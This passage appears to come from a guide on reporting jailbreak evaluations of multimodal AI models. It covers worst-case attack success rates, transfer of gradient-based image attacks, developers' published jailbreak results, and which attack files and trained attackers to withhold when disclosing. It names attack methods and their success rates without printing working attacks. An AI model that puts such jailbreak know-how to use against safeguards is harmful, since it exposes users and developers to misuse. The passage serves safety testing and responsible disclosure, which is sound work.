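The failed gradient attack belongs in the report because readers can learn from it. The image worked on its surrogate model, so the attack was set up correctly but failed to transfer to the target model. Even with zero successes on 50 behaviors, the true success rate could be almost 6%.

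Three points don't show the curve in enough detail, so the evaluator should record the query at which the attack first succeeded on each behavior. Ten successes in the first 20 queries of the search would mean something quite different from ten in the last 20. The report should also come with the full table of results for each behavior under each attack, which can identify behaviors by code number so that it contains no harmful text.

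When a report compares several systems or attacks, it should list judge error separately for each system and attack, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. The single row in the example is enough for one system's worst case because reviewers confirmed every behavior counted as broken.

### What developers report

OpenAI's 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes two kinds of jailbreak test. The company repeated jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that they no longer worked, and it ran its latest automated attackers against the new model. This combination resembles a fixed portfolio of attacks with an adaptive part. The two kinds of test measure different things, so their results are most useful when published separately.

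In a separate account of its safeguards, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement if the tests were the same, but the figure is a share of requests, not a worst case. Suppose the test had 100 harmful tasks, each tried with ten jailbreaks. Astra would have failed to refuse 85 of the 1,000 requests, and those could be spread over as few as nine tasks or as many as 85. The worst-case rate, meaning the share of tasks where at least one jailbreak avoided a refusal, could therefore be anywhere from 9% to 85%. The complete system may do better than the model alone, since OpenAI adds classifiers and monitoring after the model's own refusals. A single rate for cybersecurity also doesn't show whether jailbreaks work more often through images than through text.

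Neither the Astra figure nor Google DeepMind's unfiltered test of Gemma 4 gives a worst-case ASR over a named set of image attacks. Developers that kept the result for each behavior under each attack could calculate that rate.

Outside evaluators can apply the same method to several companies' models. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) tested seven models with standard benchmarks, adversarial attacks, multilingual requests and compliance checks. It presents leaderboards and a safety profile for each model. The profiles are more useful for judging jailbreak risk, because a model can rank higher on a leaderboard by scoring well on ordinary harmful requests, even if it scores poorly under attack.

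### What to withhold

A report can support its figures without publishing a working attack. Readers need the attack's name and principle, the budget, the judge's instructions and the results for each behavior. They seldom need the finished images, the exact prompts or the harmful answers.

The most sensitive files are those that work on many requests or many systems, such as a universal image or MAMJ's trained attacker. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this attacker could help people misuse deployed models. They say they shared their findings with the model developers, and they present their released code as a tool for safety testing. Someone with only the code would still have to pay to train the attacker, whereas publishing the trained weights would remove most of that cost.

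Low success on replay is not a good reason to publish prompts, because attackers can retry them. A saved prompt that works 29% of the time has an 82% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. However, withholding prompts gives limited protection when an attack is cheap to rediscover. AutoRISE's first collection cost only $41 to produce.

Gautam and colleagues told the affected providers about their findings on the strongest models before publication. This gives the developer of a hosted model time to fix the weakness for everyone. It helps less with an open model, because people who have already downloaded the weights can keep using the vulnerable version. There is therefore reason to withhold a working attack on an open model for longer.

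The developer needs the full attack to reproduce the problem, but the evaluator should withhold some variants and behaviors. If the developer blocks the examples it received but the withheld variants still work, the weakness remains. Another evaluator may need the withheld files to check the report, and can receive them under an agreement not to pass them on. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone edits them, lets that evaluator confirm that it received the files used in the original test.
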